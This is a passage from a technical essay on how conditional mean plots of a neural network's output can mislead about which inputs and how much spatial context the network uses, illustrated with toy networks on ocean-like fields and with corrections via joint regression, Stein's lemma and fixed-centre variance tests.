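Resampling whole snapshots avoids this estimate. With 50 snapshots, the researcher draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, computes the whole curve from them, and does this a thousand times. The standard deviation of a bin's thousand averages is its standard error. Because snapshots are drawn whole, the method never treats neighbouring pixels as separate evidence.

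The snapshots must be nearly independent. Balwada and colleagues used 30 snapshots taken ten days apart for most of their conditional means, and found that changing the number or frequency did not alter the results qualitatively. Hourly maps are too similar to treat as independent, so one has to resample blocks of consecutive hours. In the ocean simulation used by Yaradoddi and colleagues, the current speed at a given point typically changed by only 0.024 m/s after one hour, compared with 0.087 m/s after six.

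The right block length depends on how quickly the predicted quantity varies. Yaradoddi and colleagues left gaps of 48 hours between their training, validation and test periods. Their test period contains about 49 million pixels but only 41 blocks of 48 hours. Even those blocks may not be independent, since 92% of the variance in the currents they studied comes from changes with periods longer than two days. Divergence varies much faster, with 63% of its variance at periods under 13 hours, so shorter blocks might be enough for a network that predicts divergence.

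Resampling snapshots can't give a useful standard error for a bin whose pixels all come from one snapshot. Every resample that includes that snapshot gives the same average, so the estimated standard error is zero even though the evidence is weakest there. With 50 snapshots, about 36% of the resamples would omit that snapshot and leave the bin empty. Counting the snapshots in each bin, as well as the pixels, helps identify this problem.

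If 63 bins each have a correct 95% interval, about three intervals will miss the true curve by chance. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore warn against calling a curve nonlinear just because no straight line passes through all the intervals. That conclusion requires a confidence band, a wider region built to contain the whole curve with a stated probability.

The error bar also differs from the spread of the outputs. In the bin at 0, the standard error is 0.01 if the pixels are independent, but individual outputs have a standard deviation of 0.6. Cattaneo and colleagues show four data sets with very different scatter and identical binned averages. *On the local energy flux of turbulent flows* (2020) shows the spread by plotting the full distribution of the energy flux at several values of the strain, in addition to the conditional mean.

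All of these error bars are for one trained network. Bodner found that retraining from different random starting weights changed R² by less than 0.1. The effect on a conditional mean curve could be larger or smaller, and finding out requires retraining the network a few times and plotting all the curves.

### What masking hides

The bin at 4 holds about one pixel. Its average is just that pixel's output, which could easily be 0.2 or 1.4, and one value gives no estimate of s. Masking such bins is reasonable, because otherwise the ends of the curve jump up and down and draw undue attention.

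A threshold of 30 pixels would remove values of C beyond about ±3.1, which is around 160 of the 100,000 pixels. The loss is small for "difference", where those pixels account for 1.9% of the variance of the curve.

An "extremes only" network outputs C − 3.15 when C is above 3.15 and 0 otherwise. A single convolutional layer can compute this with one weight, one constant and the usual step of setting negative sums to zero. About 82 pixels get a non-zero output, and the mask removes all of them, leaving a flat line at zero. A reader would conclude that C has no effect on the network's output, even though C determines it completely.

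Here is what happens to the two networks at other thresholds:

| Minimum pixels per bin | Curve visible up to | Pixels hidden | Hidden share of the curve's variance, "difference" | Hidden share of the total output, "extremes only" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±3.45 | 0.06% | 0.8% | 70% |
| 30 | ±3.15 | 0.16% | 1.9% | 100% |
| 100 | ±2.75 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 100% |
| 750 | ±1.85 | 6.4% | 33% | 100% |

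If 25 pixels count as one independent sample, a researcher who requires 30 independent samples per bin needs a threshold of 750 pixels. This hides much more of the plot than a threshold of 30 pixels would. Equal-count bins don't solve the problem either. With ten of them, "extremes only" has an average output of 0.002 in the last bin, which is indistinguishable from zero on most plots.

I chose the cut-off of 3.15 to match the mask, but real targets can also be concentrated at the extremes. *On the local energy flux of turbulent flows* reports that regions of high strain favour a large flux of energy between scales. A mask might therefore remove bins that show much of what a network trained to predict such a flux has learned.

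The position of the mask also depends on choices unrelated to the network. With a million pixels instead of 100,000, the cutoff set by the 30-pixel threshold would move from 3.1 to 3.8. Halving the bin width with 100,000 pixels would move it from 3.1 to 2.9. Two networks may appear to respond over different ranges only because one had a larger test set.

Masking bins by count does not distort the ones that remain, because it depends only on the input values. But a slope or an explained share calculated from those bins describes only moderate conditions. Masking by the size of the error bar is riskier because the outputs then affect which bins are kept. A bin can have a wide error bar because the network responds strongly to another input there.

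Bins with few test samples usually have few training samples too, so the network may be less accurate there. Bodner saw something similar when sorting by the target. Fewer than 5% of the samples had negative buoyancy fluxes, and the network's predictions followed the true values less closely for them, probably because the training data contained so few. Bodner plotted the negative and positive fluxes in separate panels with different colour scales, which kept the rarer group visible.

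Hiding sparse bins also hides their contributions to the total. A bin's contribution is its mean times its share of the samples. For "difference", the mean in the bin at 3 is three times the mean in the bin at 1, but the bin at 1 holds about 55 times as many pixels, so it contributes about 18 times as much. Rare bins mattered more in the tracer study by Balwada and colleagues, where the downward eddy flux was about 40% larger in the simulation with a 1 km grid than in the one with a 5 km grid. They estimated that about 10 of those 40 percentage points came from small fronts covering less than 1% of the area. A plot of the contributions beneath the curve would show whether rare bins matter, provided it includes the hidden ones. The summed contribution of several sparse bins is usually more reliable than any one of their averages.

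### Bins for two inputs

With two inputs, such as the vorticity and strain in Balwada and colleagues, each bin is a rectangular cell in a plane and colour shows the average. Many of these cells hold few pixels. If we sort the 100,000 pixels by C and the independent channel Z, with cells 0.1 wide in both directions, the fullest cell holds about 159 pixels, the cell at C = 1, Z = 1 about 59, and the cell at C = 2, Z = 2 about 3. If 25 pixels count as one independent sample, even the fullest cell holds only about six independent samples.

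A 30-pixel threshold hides about 19% of the pixels in the two-way plot, compared with 0.16% in the one-way plot. For the toy network "product", which outputs C × Z, the hidden pixels account for about 77% of the variance of the output, because its largest outputs lie towards the corners of the plane, where cells contain the fewest pixels.

More data or larger cells can reduce the number of sparse bins. In the region Balwada and colleagues analysed, their 1 km simulation has about 2 million surface points per snapshot, so 30 snapshots give about 60 million. *A Framework for Data-Based Turbulent Combustion Closure* (2019) used 100 bins for each of two variables that summarize the temperature and chemical composition of a flame. Less than 3% of the cells within the range of the data were empty, and the researchers filled them by interpolating between neighbours. They found that using more than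 two variables required coarser bins; 100 bins for each of four variables would make 100 million cells.

Interpolation gives a smoother picture than masking, but readers can't tell interpolated cells from measured ones unless the plot marks them. Filling 3% of cells is probably harmless when they are scattered among non-empty ones. I would leave empty cells blank at the edge of the data, where the nearest non-empty cells may hold only one or two pixels each.

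Thin cells also inflate the explained share, because noise makes the averages differ from cell to cell. The noise increases the variance of the averages by roughly s² times the number of filled cells, divided by n. This is negligible in the one-way plot of "difference", but the two-way plot of C and Z has about 3,500 filled cells, which raises the apparent explained share from 10% to about 13% even though Z has no effect on the output. With one pixel per cell, every average equals an output and the explained share is 100%. *Mutual Information as a Figure of Merit for Optical Fiber Systems* (2014) describes the same problem with another measure of dependence, where the estimate went from too low to far too high as the number of bins per dimension increased from 2 to 500.

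### What a plot should report

Readers need the bin edges, the masking threshold, the counts, the share of data masked and the method behind the error bars. They also need to know if a different threshold would change the conclusion. Most of this fits in a caption. For "difference" it might read:

> The upper panel shows the average output given C, from 100,000 pixels in 50 snapshots. Bins are 0.1 wide, with centres at multiples of 0.1. We hide bins with fewer than 30 pixels, which removes values beyond ±3.15 (0.16% of pixels). Bars show two standard errors from 1,000 resamples of whole snapshots. The lower panel shows the counts for all bins, including hidden ones. Thresholds of 10 and 100 give the same slope within the error bars.

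The last sentence of the caption would be different for "extremes only". Its curve rises to 0.25 by C = 3.4 with a threshold of 10 but is flat with a threshold of 30.

The bin width is worth checking in the same way. *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence* (2026) reports such a check for an estimate of surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a value is. Increasing the number of bins from 120 to 400 changed the average surprisal by only 0.004 to 0.018 nats (the unit of surprisal) with the paper's smoothed method, but by 3 to 8% with an unsmoothed one. The paper also tests its method on normally distributed data, for which theory gives the answer. The equivalent test here is to run the binning code on "difference" and check whether it returns 0.2c.

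## How correlation, cancellation and interaction mislead the curve

With enough data and sensible bins, a researcher can estimate a conditional mean curve precisely and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The tempting inference is that a sloping curve means the network uses the input and a flat curve means it does not. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. If a network does not use C, changing C alone does not change its output.
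2. If a network does not use C, its average output is the same in every bin of C.
3. If a network does use C, its average output differs between bins of C.

"Use" here means that changing only C changes the output, so premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, because the other inputs also differ from bin to bin. Premise 3 is false because effects can cancel within a bin.

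### Slopes from inputs the network does not use

The failure of premise 2 is easiest to see in a linear network, which outputs aC + bN for some fixed weights a and b. Among samples with C = c, the average of N is 0.8c, so the average output is ac + 0.8bc:

m(c) = (a + 0.8b)c

The variance of the output is a² + b² + 1.6ab, and therefore

explained share = (a + 0.8b)² ÷ (a² + b² + 1.6ab)

We want to know the weight a, which is the change in output when C rises by 1 and N stays fixed. But the slope of the curve depends on both a and b.

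| Output | Change if C alone rises by 1 | Slope of the curve against C | Explained share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| N ("neighbour only") | 0 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 1.6C − N | 1.6 | 0.8 | 64% |
| N − 0.5C | −0.5 | 0.3 | 20% |
| C − N ("difference") | 1 | 0.2 | 10% |
| N − 0.8C ("balanced") | −0.8 | 0 | 0% |

"Neighbour only" never uses the central value C, yet its curve is the steepest in the table, and C accounts for almost two thirds of the variance of its output. The curve for N − 0.5C rises with C, although raising C alone lowers the output.

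More data would not help the plot distinguish "neighbour only", which uses only spatial context, from a network that uses none and outputs 0.8C + 0.6Z, where Z is the second channel at the centre. Since N = 0.8C + 0.6E, and E and Z are both standard normal and independent of C, the two networks produce pairs of C and output with the same joint distribution. Their curves, error bars, histograms and explained shares are therefore the same apart from sampling noise.

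*Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, a textbook chapter on curves of this kind, gives the example of a model that values houses by their number of rooms and ignores their living area. Larger houses have more rooms, so the average valuation still rises with living area. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a simpler case, with two binary inputs that are always equal and a model that outputs the first. The average output is 0 when the second input is 0 and 1 when it is 1. If someone set the second input by hand, the average would be ½ either way. An importance score that Janzing and colleagues compute from the conditional means credits both inputs equally, although the model ignores the second.

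Conditional mean output plots lack the property statisticians call sensitivity, which requires a method to always give an unused input an effect of zero. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) list M plots among the methods that lack it.

### The connection with omitted-variable bias

The formula a + 0.8b also appears in regression. Suppose wages depend on education and ability, and an economist regresses wages on education alone. The estimated coefficient is the effect of education plus the effect of ability times the slope of ability on education. The second term is omitted-variable bias, which arises only if the omitted variable affects the outcome and is correlated with the included one. In the toy network, C is the included variable, N is the omitted one, b is the effect of N on the output, and 0.8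 is the slope of N on C.

The relationship between the inputs need not be a straight line. *PDP, M-Plot, and ALE* (2022) gives the curve of a linear model for any joint distribution of two inputs as

m(x₁) = β₁x₁ + β₂E[X₂ | X₁ = x₁]

A network whose output is linear in X₁ can have a curve with bends and plateaus that come entirely from how X₂ varies with X₁.

With a whole stencil, every other input adds a term of this kind, and many small terms can add up to a large slope. For example, a network that averages the eight points around the centre gives each a weight of only 0.125. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with the centre, the curve against the central value still has a slope of 0.8.

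An economist often has no measurements of the omitted variable. Someone analysing a network has all of its inputs, and can use them. For a linear network with two inputs, the curves against C and N are enough. Their slopes are

s_C = a + 0.8b and s_N = b + 0.8a

and solving for a gives a = (s_C − 0.8s_N) ÷ 0.36. "Neighbour only" has slopes of 0.8 and 1, so a = 0, which is correct. "Balanced" has slopes of 0 and 0.36, so a = −0.8, also correct. This is multiple regression by hand. It becomes fragile with hundreds of correlated inputs, and with a non-linear network it gives only the best linear approximation.

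### Flat curves from cancellation

The "Balanced" network outputs N − 0.8C. When C rises by 1, N rises by 0.8 on average, and the network subtracts the same 0.8. Since N = 0.8C + 0.6E, the output is 0.6E, which is independent of C. The curve is therefore flat, and so is any other summary of the output against C, including the spread within bins. A network that ignores C and outputs 0.6Z would produce the same plot.

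Training can produce an exact cancellation like this. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a signal z is either −1 or 1. One input is z plus a disturbance η, and the other is η alone. The second input carries no information about z by itself, but subtracting it from the first recovers z perfectly. Inputs of this kind are called suppressor variables. Similarly, a network that estimates slow ocean currents from a height map containing tides could use a channel of tidal heights only to subtract the tides from the map.

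Wilming and colleagues then work out the best classifier for a more general version, in which the disturbances in the two inputs are normally distributed and only partly correlated. This classifier gives the suppressor a non-zero weight, which can be more than twice the weight of the informative input. The M plot for the suppressor is still exactly flat. This happens whenever a network matches the regression function, because its curve is then the same as the target's, and the target's average does not vary with a suppressor.

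In the running example, C is a suppressor if the target is N − 0.8C. A network with both inputs can predict this target perfectly. With N alone, the best prediction is 0.36N, which accounts for 36% of the target's variance. Someone who dropped C because its curve is flat would lose the other 64%.

Whether the flat curve is a mistake depends on the definition of importance. Wilming and colleagues follow *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) in counting an input as important only if it has some association with the target. By that standard, the M plot is right, while gradients, partial dependence and permutation importance (which scrambles an input and measures the loss of accuracy) wrongly assign importance to the suppressor. If an important channel is instead one the network needs, the M plot is wrong and the other three methods are right. *Explainable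 AI needs formalization* (2024) cautions against reading too much into the importance they assign, because a model may use an attribute only to remove its variance from other, informative inputs.

### Flat curves from interaction

Cancellation in "balanced" depends on the correlation between C and N. A curve can also be flat when the inputs are independent. "Product" outputs C × Z, and Z averages zero whatever C is, so

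m(c) = c × E[Z] = 0

The curve against Z is flat for the same reason. Each input has an explained share of 0%, although together they determine the output completely. C has a large effect, but the effect is positive in half of the samples and negative in the other half.

Molnar and colleagues simulated a similar case. They drew three independent inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and generated the target as

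Y = 3X₁ − 6X₂ + 12X₂ × [1 if X₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0] + noise

The slope against X₂ is −6 when X₃ is negative and +6 otherwise. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on 1,000 samples had an almost flat average curve for X₂. The curve shows partial dependence, but with independent inputs the conditional mean curve is the same apart from estimation error.

The simplest way to expose an interaction like the one in "product" is to plot the spread of the output. In the bin at c, the output is c × Z, which has a standard deviation of |c|, so the points fan out on both sides of a flat average. A two-way plot of C and Z shows more, with positive averages in two opposite corners and negative averages in the other two. But the corners contain few pixels, and a mask can hide most of the pattern. Splitting the samples by the sign of Z is a useful compromise. The curve against C then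 has a slope of about 0.8 where Z is positive and −0.8 where it is negative. Together, these two lines account for 64% of the variance of the output, and each line is based on half of the data.

Correlated inputs can mislead all of these checks. Suppose that a network outputs N × Z and does not use C. In the bin at c, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.64c² + 0.36, which is 0.6 at the centre and 1.7 at c = 2, so the points fan out here too. In a two-way plot of C and Z, the average is 0.8cz, so the network looks like a weaker version of "product". A two-way plot still averages over every input that is not on its axes.

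Products also make the curve depend heavily on the correlation between the inputs. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, derives the M curve for

f = 200 + X₁ − 0.5X₂ + 0.1X₁X₂

where X₁ is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and X₂ is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. With X₁ held at its mean, f rises by 0.5 for each unit of X₂.

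| Correlation of X₁ and X₂ | M curve for X₂ | Slope at X₂ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 228 + 1.94x − 0.036x² | −1.66 |
| 0 | 210 + 0.5x | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 192 − 0.94x + 0.036x² | 2.66 |

The function f is the same in every row and is a straight line in X₂ for any fixed X₁, so the correlation alone reverses the slope and adds a bend. A researcher comparing a network's curves from two oceans could easily mistake a difference in correlation for a difference in how the network responds.

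### Pooled regions and seasons

Researchers usually pool samples from many places and dates, and the pooled curve can slope the opposite way from the curve within every group. This is called Simpson's paradox. In the following invented example, a network predicts a flux in summer and in winter, and we sort its outputs by strain.

| | Low strain | Medium strain | High strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer: number of pixels | 900 | 500 | 100 |
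| Summer: average output | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter: number of pixels | 100 | 500 | 900 |
| Winter: average output | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Pooled average output | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

At low strain, for instance, the pooled average is (900 × 3 + 100 × 9) ÷ 1,000 = 3.6. The output falls with strain in both seasons, but the pooled curve rises because the high-strain bin is mostly winter pixels and the network's outputs are higher in winter. If we gave the seasons equal weight in every bin, the averages would fall from 6 to 5 to 4.

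This is omitted-variable bias again. A network's output depends only on its inputs, so if winter outputs are higher at the same strain, some other input, plausibly mixed layer depth, must differ between the seasons. Splitting the samples by season partly controls for that input, but the slope could still be wrong because regions within a season could differ in the same way.

Pooling can also blur a curve without reversing it. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* describes a random forest that estimates the probability that a penguin is female from its body measurements. In the ALE curve for all penguins, this probability falls as weight increases. Separate curves for each species show a clear cut-off that is not apparent in the pooled curve.

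A simple precaution is to draw the curve separately for each season and each large region before pooling. If the separate curves agree, differences between seasons or regions are less likely to explain the pooled slope.

### Questions the curve does answer

Grömping calls M plots unsuitable for assessing effects, knows of no scientific recommendation for them, and notes that Friedman, who introduced partial dependence plots, criticised such curves in 2001. This criticism is fair when the question is what happens if one input changes alone. But Grömping also considers it reasonable to look at a scatter plot with a fitted line if one knows its limitations, and for some questions the conditional mean is the right quantity.

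The conditional mean curve is useful for forecasting the output from a single observed variable. Suppose someone knows C at a location, but not N, and wants to predict what "neighbour only" will output there. The conditional mean curve gives a forecast of 0.8c, with a mean squared error of 0.36. A curve for the effect of changing C alone would be flat at zero, since the network does not use C. That curve describes the mechanism better, but its mean squared error as a forecast would be 1.

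A conditional mean plot is also useful for checking realism, such as whether a parameterization produces about the right average flux where strain is high. In the ocean, high strain comes with particular values of vorticity, depth and neighbouring strain, and the check should include them. Setting strain to a high value in calm water would test the network in a situation that a simulation may never produce. *TWICE* (2026), which models wages, similarly calls the average outcome at an observed value "the more natural target" when inputs such as age and tenure are correlated, although it plots partial dependence and accumulated local effects.

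Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of question with importance scores. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and then changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. This lowered the predicted risk far more when the ranking used scores based on forcing than when it used scores based on observing. In the other, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The scores based on observing recovered more of the 40 genes because they also assigned importance to genes that the model had left out.

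The same property can reveal a network's indirect dependence on a variable that was not an input. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to detect bias when a model excludes a sensitive attribute but uses others correlated with it. For example, an oceanographer could sort a network's outputs by latitude even if the network was not given latitude. A slope would show that the outputs vary systematically with latitude, but not which channels are responsible.

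### When a slope does indicate use

A slope is good evidence of use if the chosen input is independent of all the other inputs taken together. Every bin then contains the same mix of the other inputs, so a network that ignores the chosen one has the same average output in every bin, and premise 2 holds. The curve can still be flat even if the network uses the input, as "product" shows. To rule out that case, we also need to know that the input does not interact with the others, meaning the output is a function of that input plus a function of the rest.

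Two variables can be uncorrelated but still dependent. For example, a network that outputs strain in the eastward current without using the vorticity channel has a V-shaped curve against vorticity, even if strain and vorticity are uncorrelated. Molnar and colleagues show a pair of strongly dependent inputs whose dependence is missed by a standard correlation test but detected by a test for non-linear dependence. They recommend using at least one measure that can detect non-linear dependence.

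Even when the inputs are correlated, a large enough explained share can prove that the network uses the chosen input. In the running example, C accounts for 64% of the variance of N, and it cannot account for a larger share of the variance of any function of N and Z. The share is lower for curved functions, such as N², where it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. So if C accounts for more than 64% of the variance of a network's output, the network must use C. More generally, for jointly normal inputs, the threshold is the share of the chosen input's variance that the other inputs can predict. On a smooth map, the surrounding points might predict 99% of the variance of the central value. The explained share would then have to exceed 99% to prove that the network uses the centre, and few real networks have an output that depends so completely on one value.

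## From single channels to distances and spatial scales

Most of the curves so far have a channel's central value on the horizontal axis. To see how far from the center a network uses information, one might put the spatial context on that axis instead.

### Sorting outputs by context

The simplest choice is the value at one other grid point. A researcher pairs each output with the channel's value r points to the east, measures the slope of the resulting curve, and repeats this for every r. Doing the same for every position in a 21×21 stencil gives a map of 441 slopes.

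If direction doesn't matter, one can average the channel over a ring of points at distance r, or over a whole window, and sort the outputs by that average. Opposite effects then cancel, so a network that subtracts the western neighbour's value from the eastern neighbour's has a flat curve against the average of the two.

Another option is to split the channel into a smoothed part S, the average over a window, and a fine-scale part F, the central value minus S. In the running example, the smallest window holds C and N, so S = (C + N)/2 and F = (C − N)/2. These are independent, with variances of 0.9 and 0.1. The toy network "difference" outputs C − N, which is 2F, so F accounts for 100% of its variance and S for none. This split describes the network much better than sorting its outputs by C, which accounted for only 10%.

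But the spatial scales in a network's output do not show how far away the inputs it uses are. A network that outputs C uses no context, yet the smoothed part S accounts for 90% of its output variance, because C = S + F and the field itself is mostly smooth. "Neighbour only" outputs N = S − F and has the same two variance shares, and only the sign of the slope against F distinguishes it from the network that outputs C.

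With larger windows, S and F are usually correlated. Splitting a map into waves of different lengths reduces this problem. Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak (2026), in *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile*, did this with cosine waves for a simulated sandpile, a grid on which added grains occasionally set off avalanches. They trained a convolutional network to recognise states just before an extreme avalanche, and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks such a state above a quiet one. Guessing gives 0.5. The number of grains alone gave 0.95 to 0.97, so a network could do well by counting. The researchers therefore removed grains at random until every image held the same number. The network still reached 0.80 to 0.87, so it was using the arrangement of the grains.

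The most informative waves measured the contrast between the middle of the grid and its edges. To find out if the network used anything else, Orzechowski and colleagues sorted the images into 20 groups with similar contrast and compared images only within a group. The AUC was still 0.70 to 0.75. If the output depended on this contrast alone, the AUC would have been close to 0.5, but not exactly 0.5 because contrast still varies slightly within each group.

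### The correlation-length trap

Suppose a network outputs only C, and its input channel is a normal field in which two points r apart have a correlation of exp(−r/5). Among samples where the value r points away is x, C averages exp(−r/5)x. The slope is therefore 0.82 at a distance of 1 point, 0.37 at 5 points and 0.14 at 10.

A plot of these slopes shows how the field's correlation falls with distance, and we could have drawn it without the network. The network uses none of the values up to ten points away, although the plot makes it look as if it does, with more weight on the nearer ones.

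The next table adds a smoother field and a network that does use context. The network averages 11 points in a row, the centre point and the 5 on each side of it.

| Network | Correlation of the field | Slope at 0 points | At 5 points | At 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre only | exp(−r/5) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Centre only | exp(−r/20) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Average of 11 points | exp(−r/5) | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

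At a distance of 10 points, the centre-only network keeps 61% of its central slope in the smoother field, while the network that averages 11 points keeps 27% in the rougher field. Anyone comparing these two profiles would wrongly conclude that the centre-only network uses more spatial context.

Plotting the output against a ring average is more misleading than plotting it against a single point. On a two-dimensional grid with the first correlation, the average of the four points 5 steps north, south, east and west of the centre predicts C better than any one of them does. For the centre-only network, using this average instead of a single point raises the slope from 0.37 to 0.91 and the explained share from 14% to 33%.

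The field's own correlation is a useful reference curve to draw on the same axes. In a normal field with one channel, any centre-only network has straight-line slopes proportional to that correlation, even if the network is non-linear. Slopes that clearly depart from this pattern are therefore evidence that the network uses context. For example, the 11-point average still has 73% of its central slope at a distance of 5 points, where the correlation is 37%. Slopes that match the pattern are much weaker evidence that the network ignores context, because the effects of context can cancel in a slope.

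One can also avoid the trap by changing the horizontal axis, in the running example to N − 0.8C, the part of the neighbour that the centre doesn't predict. This quantity is independent of C, so a centre-only network's curve is flat. The "neighbour only" curve has a slope of 1 and the "difference" curve a slope of −1, which are the weights these networks give to N. In a full stencil, the slope would also include the effects of other points correlated with N.

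### Regressing on all the points together

To separate the points from one another, we can put them all into one regression:

output ≈ constant + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … 

Let K be the covariance matrix of the inputs, and let c be the list of covariances between each input and the output. Least squares gives b = K⁻¹c. This extends the two-input correction from the previous section to the whole stencil. For the centre-only network above, b is 1 at the centre and 0 everywhere else.

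Regression recovers the weights of any linear network. Real networks are not linear, but if the inputs are normal the coefficients still have an exact meaning, because of a result called Stein's lemma. Start with one standard normal input. Its density p satisfies p′(x) = −x p(x), so integrating by parts gives

E[f′(X)] = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = ∫ x f(x) p(x) dx = E[X f(X)]

The boundary term vanishes because p falls to zero so quickly. For many correlated normal inputs with mean zero, the gradient of the density is −K⁻¹x p(x), and the same steps give

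E[∇f(X)] = K⁻¹ E[X f(X)] = K⁻¹c = b

The left side is the Jacobian (the derivatives of the output with respect to every input) averaged over the data. So for normally distributed inputs, the joint regression coefficients equal the average Jacobian.

In *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation*, Raanes, Stordal and Lorentzen (2023) sketch this proof for simulators whose derivatives are unavailable. They stress that the regression estimates the average gradient, not the gradient at a point. The function doesn't have to be smooth everywhere. *Learning Combinations of Sigmoids Through Gradient Estimation* (2017) states the lemma for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere and have finite average derivatives, which covers networks that set negative sums to zero.

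A simple check uses a network that outputs C when C is positive and 0 otherwise. Its derivative with respect to C is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5. The separate slopes are 0.5 against C and 0.4 against N. The joint coefficients are (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) ÷ 0.36 = 0.5 for C and (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 0.36 = 0 for N.

Multiplying the lemma by K also explains the trap. It gives c = K E[∇f], and if every input has variance 1,

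slope against point j = sum over all points k of (correlation of j and k) × (average derivative with respect to k)

A map of separate slopes is therefore the average Jacobian blurred by the field's correlations. The formula a + 0.8b from the previous section is a special case of this, for a linear network with two inputs.

Someone with access to the network can calculate the Jacobian directly, so the regression is mainly useful when only the saved inputs and outputs are available. Averaging also hides some effects in both methods. "Product" outputs C × Z, so its derivative with respect to C is Z, which has an average of zero. *Identifying the relevant dependencies of the neural network response* (Wunsch, Friese and colleagues, 2018) instead averages the absolute values of the derivatives, which gives 0.8 here. It also averages the absolute second derivatives, which can reveal interactions.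 In one of its tests, two classes of data differed only in whether two inputs had a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, and the mixed second derivative was the most influential term. But the paper's network used smooth functions. A network that sets negative sums to zero is made up of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

### The same correction in neuroscience

Neuroscientists met this problem when measuring which parts of an image a neuron responds to. They show an animal many random images and average the ones that came just before the neuron fires. This spike-triggered average is also a conditional mean, but of the inputs given the output. For images with mean zero, it is proportional to c, so correlations in the images blur it.

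*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) applies the method to artificial networks and notes that the plain average is unbiased only if the distribution of images is spherically symmetric, as it is for independent normal pixels. For correlated images, the standard correction is to multiply the average by the inverse of the covariance matrix. *Estimating smooth and sparse neural receptive fields with a flexible spline basis* (2021) gives the formula for this "whitened" average, which is the result of a least-squares regression on all pixels together.

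The correction makes the estimates noisier. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, regressing on both multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient by about 1/(1 − ρ²), compared with uncorrelated inputs. This factor is 2.8 for a correlation of 0.8 and 50 for 0.99. In *Transformation of stimulus correlations by the retina* (2013), the researchers could estimate receptive fields from images whose correlations fell off exponentially, but natural movies were too correlated for the number of spikes they could record. A network can supply far more samples than a neuron, but maps on a fine grid may be even smoother than natural movies.

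A more serious limit is that Stein's lemma needs normal inputs. In *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek simulated a cell that fires when a patch of a photograph matches a template closely enough, and calculated the spike-triggered average without sampling noise. After the standard correction, the average had an overlap of only 0.14 with the true template, where 1 would be perfect. A method that searches for the most informative pattern reached 0.92. The correction worked when they replaced the photographs with normal noise that had the same correlations. It also works for any input distribution if the response is linear, so the failure requires both non-normal inputs and a non-linear response.

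Both occur in ocean data. In the eastward current discussed earlier, strain equals the absolute value of vorticity. If a network uses only vorticity and outputs its absolute value, a regression on both channels gives strain a coefficient of 1 and vorticity a coefficient of 0, even though the network does not use strain. For real maps, it is safer to treat the coefficients as the best linear summary of the network and to check them against the Jacobian where possible.

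### What varies when the centre is fixed

A better test for context compares the network's outputs across samples whose central values match in every channel. If the network is deterministic, any variation in these outputs comes from context, because a network that used only the centre would give the same output for every sample. The test doesn't require normally distributed inputs or a linear network.

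We can measure it as a share of the total:

remainder = E[Var(f | all channels at the centre)] ÷ Var(f)

This is 1 minus the explained share, calculated by conditioning on all the central channels instead of one. C accounts for 10% of the variance of "difference" and Z adds nothing, so 90% remains. The next table gives the results for all the toy networks and for the network 0.8C + 0.6Z, whose plot against C was identical to that of "neighbour only".

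| Output | Explained share of C | Remainder with C and Z fixed | Uses context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N ("neighbour only") | 64% | 36% | Yes |
| 0.8C + 0.6Z | 64% | 0% | No |
| C − N ("difference") | 10% | 90% | Yes |
| N − 0.8C ("balanced") | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| C × Z ("product") | 0% | 0% | No |

The test gives the correct result in every row, including those where cancellation or interaction made the ordinary curves flat. All the central channels must be fixed, because with only C fixed, "product" would have a remainder of 100%, all of it due to Z. The network must also be deterministic when it runs, and points near the edge of the map should be left out because many networks fill the missing part of the stencil there with zeros.

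The reasoning comes from work on turbulence models. Moreau, Teytaud and Bertoglio point out in *Optimal estimation for Large-Eddy Simulation of turbulence* that the best possible prediction of a quantity from a set of variables has zero error only if those variables determine the quantity completely. Adding variables can never increase this error. They applied the idea to quantities from a fine simulation to see which variables were worth building a model on. The result is sharper for a network's output, because the whole stencil determines the output exactly.

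Matching samples are hard to find. Nine channels with ten bins each make a billion cells, and four million pixels would leave nearly all of them empty. Wider bins hold more pixels but create a false remainder, because the central values still vary inside each bin. A network that outputs C would appear to have about 2% of its variance left with bins 0.5 wide, and 8% with bins 1 wide. Moreau and colleagues choose the cell size by computing the averages on one part of the data and measuring their error on the rest. For more than three variables, they replace the bins with a neural network.

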